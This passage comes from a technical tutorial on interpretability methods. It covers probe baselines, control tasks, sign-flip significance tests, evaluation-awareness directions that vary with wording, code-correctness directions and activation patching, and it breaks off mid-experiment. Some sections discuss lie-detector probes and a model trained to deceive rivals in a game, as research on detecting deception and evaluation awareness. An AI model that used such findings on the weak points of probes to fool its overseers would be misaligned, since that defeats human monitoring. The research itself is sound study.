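The check that takes the least compute is to train a classifier on the text of the training pairs, without using the network, and test it on the same held-out pairs as the direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a good set of four baselines, which it uses to check a probe for unsafe prompts. One classifier counts words and gives rare words more weight, a second also counts pairs of adjacent words, and a third counts sequences of three to five characters. The fourth baseline is the length of the prompt. To pass the check, the direction must score higher than the best of the four.

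When the pairs contrast singular and plural subjects, the word counter should score about 0.5 if no noun appears in both the training and test pairs. The character counter can still learn that a final "s" marks the plural. If it scores as well as the direction, the test pairs can't show whether the direction reflects grammatical number or spelling.

When the text-only score is high, the test set can't show whether the direction depends on vocabulary. The evaluation-awareness dataset that Noël classified by word counts had this problem, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same classifier averaged 0.515 when the labels were scrambled, so the high score did not come from overfitting.

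Activation probes sometimes clearly outperform classifiers that use only word counts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier did much worse than an activation probe on the evaluation datasets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that word counts are also a poor guide to sentiment, because a phrase like "not bad" is praise even though it contains the word "bad".

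### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Shuffling the labels at random is a poor test for this, because no probe can predict random labels on new data, however much it has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a better test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, while studying probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so if "dog" was assigned "adverb", it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only if it can identify each word and has memorised its tag.

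They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was just 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it could have memorised nearly all the tags.

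Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain its small lead in accuracy. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used selectivity to track when 12 concepts become decodable as a model trains.

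For minimal pairs, the equivalent control randomly picks which form of each noun counts as positive. "Men" might be positive and "man" negative, but "table" positive and "tables" negative. If a probe trained on these labels does well on new sentences with the same nouns, the train/test split allows it to memorise each noun's labels. Splitting the pairs so that no noun appears in both sets should bring the control's accuracy down to 50%.

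The same kind of scrambling can control for other nuisance variables. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

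### Flipping the signs of the differences

Paired accuracy and AUROC both score a direction on pairs, but they can give different results. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the positive member scores higher than its partner, while AUROC is the share of all positive-negative combinations in which the positive scores higher. If three pairs score (5, 4), (3, 2) and (1, 0), with the positive member first, the paired accuracy is 100%, but the AUROC is only 6/9 = 0.67 because content moves the scores more than the property does. Paired accuracy is enough to show that the property shifts the activations, but a monitor that scores one input at a time needs a good AUROC.

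To find out whether a result could be chance, take the direction w from the training pairs and compute the score difference for each held-out pair:

sᵢ = w · (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

If the direction had nothing to do with the property, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. So the researcher flips the signs at random, recomputes the average, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of flipped averages at least as far from zero as the real one) / (B + 1)

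The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one that chance could have produced. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without it, the p-value would be zero whenever no flip reached the real result, which no finite number of flips can justify.

The test doesn't assume a normal distribution and works for small samples, but a very small sample can't give a very small p-value. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that with n pairs, p is at least 2/2ⁿ. This is the chance that n random signs all agree. Getting p below 0.01 takes at least eight pairs, or 13 with a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers. Pairs that share a noun should share a sign, so ten sentences about "man" and "men" count as one pair.

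Noël and others also use sign flips for a different purpose, to build control directions:

d_flipped = (1/n) Σ εᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), where εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

Randomly flipping the labels within pairs keeps the texts, the activations and the estimator, and removes only the consistent labelling. However, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that this control can score as well as the real direction. If every difference is exactly v, the average after flipping is a multiple of v, so it points along v or directly away from it. The average is shorter than v, but AUROC ignores length, so a control that points along v gets the same score as the real direction.

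Real pairs differ from one another, which weakens the effect without removing it. If u is the unit vector along the average difference, the cosine between a flipped direction and the real one has a standard deviation of about

A = √(average of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

For the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), A is 2/√5 = 0.89. For a direction against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that Luo and colleagues examined in Qwen3-14B, A was 0.606. The cosines between the flipped directions and the real one had a measured standard deviation of 0.577, and a quarter of them were above 0.5. Adding pairs doesn't reduce this spread, because the part of the flipped average along u and the rest of it shrink at the same rate.

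This control is harder to beat when the pairs agree more closely. Luo and colleagues stress that the overlap doesn't make the p-value invalid, but it limits what we can conclude from a failure to beat the control. They recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines, which requires only the stored activations. Flipping the signs of the held-out score differences avoids the problem because that test compares the sizes of the averages, and the flipped averages shrink as pairs are added.

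### Random directions and the search over layers

A direction drawn at random from the whole space barely overlaps with the real one. In Qwen3-14B, the cosines between random directions and the real one had a standard deviation of 0.014. Luo and colleagues also drew directions from the first eight principal components of the activations, and for these the standard deviation was 0.34. These directions are a harder control because they respond to the things that differ most between texts.

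Random directions can still separate two groups surprisingly well. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' average activations and Σ the covariance within a group. For a random direction, Noël derives an expected squared separation, in standard deviations, of about

‖δ‖² / (sum of the variances of all entries)

where the sum is the trace of Σ. If this ratio is 1/16, the typical separation is 0.25 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.57. Noël's formula predicted 0.57 for the evaluation-awareness data, and random directions at a single layer actually averaged 0.599. The formula assumes that both groups have the same covariance, which multiple-choice questions and chat messages probably don't.

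These averages exceed 0.5 because the score ignores which side comes out higher. A random direction is equally likely to point either way, so its plain AUROC averages exactly 0.5. Noël, following earlier studies, used the distance from 0.5, which treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7. Folding paired accuracy in this way would be badly misleading. If all the differences were the same vector, nearly every random direction would rank all the pairs correctly or all of them wrongly, and folding would give both a perfect score. Someone who built the pairs knows which end of the direction is positive, so they have no reason to fold.

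Every control should also go through the same search as the real direction. A researcher who reports the best of 32 layers should also pick the best layer for each control, then compare the real maximum with the distribution of control maxima. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for dictionary features. The largest difference over all features between two groups of texts was 31.55. Across 200 random relabellings, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

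Real directions at neighbouring layers resemble each other, so drawing a fresh random direction at each layer would give the control more independent tries and an unfairly high maximum. Noël matched the similarity between neighbouring layers, but the random directions still diverged faster than the real ones across more distant layers, so Noël preferred sign flips as the main control.

### New formats and unwanted properties

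A direction that beats all these controls may still work only for the phrasing it came from. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) built an honesty direction from questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 in all five models on the original phrasing, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of held-out questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back.

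*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found the opposite for a probe of whether an answer is correct. The probe kept an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to unseen questions. But the paraphrases only added phrases such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the answer, which is a much easier test, so the two results don't really conflict.

How well a direction transfers can depend on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a truth direction from one set of arithmetic statements transferred poorly to factual statements when the prompts contained only the statements. When the prompts told the model to judge whether the statements were true, the average AUROC rose to 0.96.

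A probe can also score below chance when transferred to new data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained a probe on lies in a setting that reverses the usual expectation of honesty. On ordinary true and false statements, the probe scored about 0.28. A direction unrelated to truth would score 0.5, so this one was related to truth but ranked the statements backwards.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how such a reversal can arise. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't tell the truth from the answer the game calls for, because there the two are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that training had taught to deceive rivals every time, this probe had an AUROC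 of 0.006 at the last layer. It would be easy to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the truth perfectly from the same activations. (It had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the value, it may have been reading a copy of the input.)

The direction should stay fixed during a transfer test. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instructions. Probes trained separately for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. On the variant where the new probe scored 0.080, the fixed one scored 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies. Refitting caused the large differences between variants.

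A more deliberate test uses examples in which the property conflicts with something it usually accompanies, much as Devbunova did by putting user messages into benchmark format. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such datasets for truth. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is false but in the right one. A probe that detects obedience to the instruction will score "[11]" higher. In another dataset, the context makes the false answer more likely, and in the remaining one, the model plays a character who privately believes the false answer.

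All eight published probes in the test failed on at least one of the three datasets. A new probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that break instructions, passed on all three. This suggests that the training data caused the failures, since all the probes were linear and differed mainly in what they were trained on.

### Thirty-six wordings for one contrast

Most of these checks use a single set of pairs, but Noël tested what happens when the same contrast is expressed in other words. Six wordings announce an evaluation, such as a benchmark, a safety test or a trial under human oversight, and six describe ordinary use, such as a private chat or a coding assistant. Combining each evaluation wording with each ordinary-use wording around identical task text gives 36 wording pairs. For each pair, Noël computed a difference of means and tested it on 400 separate prompts. The score was the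 largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 across all layers.

The direction depended much more on the wording than on the tasks. Two directions from the same wording pair, each built from half of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wording pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all wordings, 40% was specific to the evaluation wording, and 32% was specific to the deployment wording.

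Differences in phrasing don't fully explain the low similarity. A leaderboard and a team of human supervisors are different kinds of evaluation, so a model could plausibly represent them differently. But studies of evaluation awareness report one score under one name, so readers can't tell which kind of evaluation it refers to.

The wording also changed conclusions about model size. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and correlated the scores with the logarithm of size. Over the 36 wordings the correlation ran from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. The three directions below share the same evaluation wording, about a supervised trial, and differ only in the deployment wording:

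| Deployment wording | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could have reported that larger models are more aware of evaluation by using only the first wording, or that they are less aware by using only the third. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) did publish opposite trends, and both correlations lie within Noël's range.

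Correlations over four models can easily be extreme by chance, so Noël checked whether the slopes were noise by splitting the 400 prompts in half. The 36 slopes from one half correlated with those from the other at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using half the data, so each wording produces its own fairly stable trend. In two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the correlations were again positive for some wordings and negative for others, but the split was less even, with 67% and 83% positive.

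Noël also ran sign flips on Manek's released pairs, which are 204 questions with the answer letter swapped. The flipped directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190 and the floor from the flipped directions was 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout. None of the four models scored clearly above its floor under both layouts.

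Given Luo and colleagues' finding, Noël's term "content-free" may be misleading for flipped directions, which can stay aligned with the real one and can score well when the score is folded, even if they point backwards. However, random directions, which have no such alignment, set about the same floor on these pairs. The more likely explanation for the floor is that the test set is too easy to separate, as the word counts suggested.

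One published trend, the rise in Chaudhary and colleagues' scores with model size, held up better. When Noël subtracted the amount that searching over layers would produce by chance, the correlation across 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Sign flips would be a stronger test, but they would have required rerunning models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Why more test items barely help

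Noël used generalizability theory to divide the variance of the scores among the model, the wording, the test items and their interactions. Psychologists developed this method for measurements that depend on the choice of questions or examiners. For the Qwen2.5 models, the choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

The theory also gives a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well a study can rank models. For k wordings and n blocks of test items it is

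reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between the models' long-run averages. W measures how much the models' relative scores change with the wording, I measures how much they change with the items, and R is what remains. The formula omits any wording effect that raises every model's score equally, because it doesn't change the ranking.

With one wording and one sample of items, the usual design, Noël estimates a reliability of 0.018. Adding items makes I/n and R/(kn) vanish, but W stays at full size:

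reliability with one wording and unlimited items = M / (M + W) = 0.021

So W must be about 47 times as large as M. The table shows that this is because the smallest model has the highest score with the private-chat wording, while the largest model has the highest score with the agent wording. Testing on a million prompts would measure the scores more precisely, but the two wordings would still disagree about which model scores highest.

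Adding wordings makes W/k vanish instead. With items fixed at the study's four blocks, what remains is

reliability with unlimited wordings = M / (M + I/4) = 0.541

which makes I only about 3.4 times as large as M. That is still too much for a reliability of 0.8, the conventional standard, so a good study would need more wordings and more items. If these variances are right, even a study with unlimited items would need about 190 wordings, since W/k has to fall to a quarter of M. Noël's own recommendation of about nine wordings assumes that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. For OLMo-2, where the measured differences between models were larger, the formula gives ten.

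The exact numbers deserve little confidence because the main estimates come from four small models of one family, which leaves three degrees of freedom for the variance between models. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, where the reliability of a single wording was 0.263. But in all three families, changing the wording changed the models' ranking more than changing the items did. The study also doesn't test whether models represent that they are being evaluated. A model could represent this clearly even if a difference of means from one wording measures it badly.

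### A second case: correct and incorrect programs

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, also found that results depended on the researcher's choices, in this case for code correctness, which can be tested objectively. They looked for directions that separate working programs from faulty ones in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tried 576 configurations that varied the estimator, the token position, the prompt around the program and the source of the training pairs. The task was to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would give 25%.

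The difference of means beat PCA on centred differences on both benchmarks, and no other choice had the same best setting on both. The best position depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external software libraries, directions from activations averaged over the program were right 71% to 77% of the time, against 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, the last token was right 65% to 75% of the time, against 50% to 64% for the average. These opposite effects cancelled in the pooled results, so position seemed to explain less than 1% of the variance.

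The source of the training pairs affected accuracy most on BigCodeBench. Accuracy there averaged 52% with pairs from the benchmark itself, 35% with pairs from another benchmark and 22% with pairs written by a language model. On HumanEval, switching from the benchmark's own pairs lowered accuracy by only 7 or 8 points.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tried nearly ideal minimal pairs. They introduced a single fault into a working program, for example by replacing a plus with a minus, and kept only versions that failed the benchmark's tests. On BigCodeBench, the resulting directions scored 83.3% on held-out pairs of the same kind but 19.6% when used to rank the benchmark's real candidates. This was below guessing and far below the 56.7% for directions from ordinary, loosely matched pairs. On HumanEval, the minimal-pair directions did only slightly worse than the ordinary ones, at 47.6% against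 52.8%.

Part of the failure came from using the single-fault pairs to choose the layer. Choosing it on BigCodeBench's own programs raised the score to 32.9%, but even the best layer reached only 36.8%. Rewriting the faulty programs with different variable names and structure made no difference. The artificial faults may look like damage to otherwise good code, whereas a model's own failed attempts are usually fluent and fail for other reasons. A direction that detects damage would therefore do well on the artificial faults but poorly on the model's own failures.

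Matching pairs more tightly removes nuisance variables, but it can also narrow the property to one unusual form, so it doesn't always give a better direction. The remedy is to test the direction on naturally occurring examples as well as held-out pairs, and to use some of the natural examples when choosing the layer.

### What to report

The most useful results to publish are the scores for each wording, including the low ones. An average of 0.80 could come from ten wordings that all score about 0.80, or from eight at 0.90 and two at 0.40, and the difference matters a lot to anyone who plans to use the direction.

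Comparing a score with a control requires the control's spread as well as its average. In Manek's data, the published score for the smallest Qwen2.5 model was 0.211. The sign-flip control averaged 0.148 under one prompt layout, and the published score was 2.07 standard deviations above that. Under the other layout, the control averaged 0.206, and the published score was 0.18 standard deviations above it. The published materials don't record which layout Manek used.

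Implementation details can matter more than the wording. Noël reconstructed the published method in 12 ways that all fitted its description, varying which layers counted, which tokens were averaged, whether long prompts were cut off and how line endings were stored. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single source.

Confidence intervals should treat both the pairs and the wordings as samples. Suppose six wordings give paired accuracies of 92%, 88%, 85%, 81%, 66% and 62%, each on 400 test pairs. The average is 79%. Treating all 2,400 results as independent gives a 95% interval of 77% to 81% for the average accuracy of these six wordings on other pairs. Treating the six accuracies as a sample gives an interval of 66% to 92% for the average over all possible wordings of this kind. Most claims about a property such as evaluation awareness need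 the wider interval, because they are meant to apply beyond the wordings tested.

If every wording uses the same test pairs, the researcher can get an interval for the average by resampling. Each round draws a new set of wordings and a new set of pairs from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average. The interval will tend to be too narrow if there are only a few wordings. Either calculation also assumes that the wordings resemble those other people would choose, which is doubtful when one person wrote them all. The assumption is more believable if several colleagues write some of the wordings independently, before anyone has seen a score.

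## Swapping activations between the members of a pair

A direction can pass all of these tests and still not influence what the model does next, as with the unused plural features Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70m. To find out whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### One patch, step by step

Activation patching takes three runs. With "The men in the park" as the source and "The man in the park" as the receiving input, they are:

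1. Run the source input and store its activations.
2. Run the receiving input and record the output.
3. Run the receiving input again, but replace the activation at one chosen place with the stored one from the source run. Let the model compute everything after that place from the new value, and record the output.

The usual measure of the output is a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the measure here is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose that it is +3 in the source run, which makes "are" about 20 times as likely as "is". In the receiving run it is −2, and after the patch it is +2. The normalised effect is the share of the distance between the two runs that the patch covers:

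(patched − receiving) / (source − receiving) = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source's preference. The effect is negative if the patch pushes the output away from the source, and it can also exceed 1.

The ratio becomes unstable when the two runs hardly differ. If their logit differences are only 0.1 apart, a meaningless shift of 0.1 counts as a full effect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, kept only pairs that the model answered correctly with an absolute logit difference above 1. This is sensible, but it limits the result to inputs the model already handles well.

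The normalised effect depends on the choice of measure. If "are" and "is" were the only possible words, the same three runs would give "are" probabilities of 0.95, 0.12 and 0.88, and the normalised effect would be 0.91. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared such choices systematically and recommended the logit difference, partly because probabilities can hide components that make the right answer less likely. If "are" has a probability of 0.02 before the patch, a harmful component can lower it by 0.02 at most, whereas a logit has no lower limit. However, the logit difference ignores every token except "are" and "is", so a patch that makes "banana" the most likely next word could still score 0.8. Checking the top prediction would reveal this and takes no extra runs.

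Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of making the second input. One adds strong random noise to the embeddings of the key words. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", which produces a minimal pair. To see where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts, they patched its perceptron outputs in a window of five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as an earlier study had reported, but with replaced words the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

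They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". One early attention head normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and two of the three measures they used made it look harmful. Replacing words gave a sharper peak than noise for some arithmetic tasks in another model, so noise doesn't always exaggerate. But the two methods picked out different heads under every measure, so which heads seem to matter depends on how the researcher made the second input.

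### Restoring and corrupting

A researcher who wants to explain the plural verb can patch in either direction. Restoring inserts an activation from the plural run into the singular run. A large effect means that this activation is sufficient to produce the plural verb, given everything else in the singular run. Corrupting inserts an activation from the singular run into the plural run. A large effect here means that the activation it replaced is necessary for the plural verb, given everything else in the plural run.

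The two directions can disagree completely. Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, both carry number to the final position, and the researcher patches only A. The normalised effects depend on how later layers combine the heads:

| How the model produces the plural verb | Restoring A | Corrupting A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 0 |
| It needs both heads | 0 | 1 |
| Each head contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

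Corrupting alone would miss A in the first case, and restoring alone would miss it in the second. If the heads' contributions add up, as in the last row, both directions give the same result, so a large gap between them suggests that the heads interact. When Solinsky and Pakhomov exchanged the plural feature in Llama-3.1-8b, the effects in the two directions were similar, which suggests little interaction there.

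Whether a component counts as "sufficient" or "necessary" therefore depends on the rest of the run. Later components can also compensate when an earlier one changes, so a swap in the corrupting direction may have little effect even if the model normally uses the component.

### Patches that always work

Replacing the residual stream at every token position of one layer with the stream from the source run gives an effect of exactly 1, as long as both inputs have the same number of tokens. Later layers compute everything from the stream, so the rest of the computation, including the output, is identical to the source run. This is true at every layer, even in a network with random weights, so the result gives no information about where the model stores number.

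Replacing the vector at some single positions is also guaranteed to work. Before the first layer, the two inputs differ only at "man" and "men", so replacing that one vector reproduces the source's prediction. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final position alone, so replacing the vector there does the same. A chart of effects by layer and position will therefore always show a strong effect at the changed word in the early layers and at the final token in the late ones. The layers in between are more informative because they show where the effect moves from one position to the other, as it did between "dog" and "was" in Tuomi's hot-dog sentences.

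### Patching part of a vector

A patch of a whole vector transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that place. At the changed word this includes the identity of the word as well as its number. To transfer only one property, the researcher replaces the part of the activation that lies along a direction u of length 1:

h_patched = h_receiving + [u · (h_source − h_receiving)] u

Suppose the singular activation is (−1, 4), the plural one is (1, 6), and u is (1, 0). The patched activation is then (1, 4), where the first entry comes from the plural run and the second is unchanged. Patching a subspace with several perpendicular directions requires one such term for each direction.

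*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that activations are sums of bound pairs, each consisting of a filler and a role, which could explain why one part of a vector would hold one property. In "the actor will see the chef", the pairs are actor–subject, see–verb and chef–object. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector gives each pair its own pattern, so "chef" as the object differs from "chef" as the subject. Changing the object then replaces one term of the sum and leaves the others unchanged, which is the aim of a subspace patch. For simple sentences of this form, such sums accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models at the full stop. This is a good approximation, but the remaining variance may include interactions that a clean swap would disturb.

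A difference of means or a probe can supply u. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, instead searches for the directions whose exchange has the right effect on the output. It works as follows:

1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task, with a named variable.
2. For many pairs of inputs, use the algorithm to compute what the output should be if that variable came from the source and everything else from the receiving input.
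3. Rotate the network's activations with a matrix, exchange the first k coordinates between the two runs, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the network, after the exchange, gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

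Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with addition in *MIB*. The variable is whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. The receiving input is 17 + 25, where the algorithm carries, and the source is 30 + 47, where it doesn't. If the algorithm adds 17 + 25 with the source's value for the carry, it outputs 32. This target is a stricter test than the plural verb in the earlier example, because neither input produces 32 by itself. A patch that transferred everything would give 77, and one that transferred nothing would give 42. When the only variable is singular or plural, the target is always the source's own verb, so the accuracy can't show whether the patch moved anything besides number.

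### Which methods find causal variables

*MIB* is a benchmark of methods for locating mechanisms inside language models. Half of it covers circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that produce most of the model's behavior on a task. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference in each activation between the two runs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

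Mueller and colleagues found that a refined version of the estimate, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, performed best overall and beat exact patching in some cases. On the John-and-Mary task in the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, circuits found by exact patching deviated from the full model's behaviour by 0.49, while those found by the refined estimate deviated by 0.02. On this scale, 0 is a perfect match and random circuits score 0.72. On GPT-2 the two methods were about equally good. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that exact patching tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing several together, for the reason shown in the two-head table.

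The other half of the benchmark concerns variables such as the carry, or the country, continent and language of a city. For the city variables, half of the prompts ask about the exchanged attribute and half ask about another one. Exchanging the country should change the answer to "Which country is Paris in?" but not the answer to a question about Paris's continent. A patch that changes all the attributes or none of them therefore gets about half of these cases right.

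Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a follow-up competition on the same benchmark. Only one team entered this half, with two extensions of distributed alignment search. Both pass the rotated activation through tanh, a function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and one also adds a small neural network. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over layers:

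| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |
| Selected dictionary features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Selected entries of the vector | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| The same with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| The same with tanh and a small network | 83 | 70 | 72 | – |

Distributed alignment search came first in the original benchmark. It had an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues say, because it alone built its features with the algorithm's help, while its rivals could only select from features that already existed. The comparison between those rivals is more surprising. Sparse autoencoders exist to provide better units than the raw entries of a vector, yet their dictionary features did no better. (Mueller and colleagues call these raw entries "neurons", although they are mostly entries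 of the residual stream and not the perceptron units discussed earlier.)

No method found the carry convincingly. Results were at chance in Gemma-2 2B and a little better in Llama, perhaps because Llama's tokenizer keeps a two-digit number as a single token. The models may add without a carry variable, or they may encode one in a form that these methods can't isolate. The tanh version didn't help here, despite its large gains on the city variables.

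### Dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search selects directions for their effect on the output, but a subspace patch can produce that effect through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Makelov and colleagues constructed such cases in 2023. An invented activation with two entries illustrates this. The first entry is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every normal input, although later layers would respond with a plural verb if it rose. The plural activation is therefore (1, 0) and the singular one (−1, 0).

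Patching along the first entry does nothing, because nothing downstream depends on it. Patching along the second also does nothing, because the two runs have the same value there. But the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 picks up the difference in the first entry and spreads it over both:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1 and the model produces "are". A researcher searching for effective directions would find this one and wrongly conclude that the model uses it for number. Replacing the whole vector shows the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and the verb stays singular. When replacing part of a vector has a much larger effect than replacing all of it, there is reason to suspect a dormant pathway.

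Wu and colleagues replied that such constructions might not be common in practice. How common they are affects how much to trust published results, but the example above shows only that the failure is possible.

### Activations the network never produces

A patch can create activations that don't occur in normal runs, and the dormant pathway is one case of this problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is almost unavoidable when one exchanges individual entries. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Given enough exchanges, the same happens with every shape except a box aligned with the axes. The paper also measured departures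 from the natural distribution in all three of the common methods it tested: shifting activations by a difference of means, reconstructing them with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search.

A departure does no harm if later layers ignore it. If a layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the result is unchanged. Trouble starts when the unusual activation switches on something that is normally off. Grant and colleagues give a small example with two classes of activations:

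- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The network chooses class A whenever any of three hidden units is active. One of these units adds the first two entries of the activation, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The result is zero or negative for all four natural activations, so the unit is inactive for all of them. The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now chooses class A, but only because this unit is active.

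The output alone would suggest that the experiment had found the mechanism for class A. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this counts as an error depends on the claim. The experiment does show that the shift controls the output, but it gives a false picture of how the network normally recognises class A. Unusual activations can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the same shift produces the expected class in some contexts and a third class in others, so tests in a few contexts can miss the problem.

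Matched pairs reduce the risk but don't remove it. Exchanging part of a vector can't move the receiving activation further than the distance between the two members' activations, which is small in a good pair. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search for patched activations that are far from the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

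Liu and Chen tested in September 2026 whether distance is the right concern. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit activated only above a threshold slightly higher than any of their prompts reached, so normal behaviour stayed the same. Their prompts were minimal pairs for subject-verb agreement, such as "The keys near the cabinet", and for the gender of a pronoun. By switching the planted units off, they could tell exactly which successful patches depended on them.

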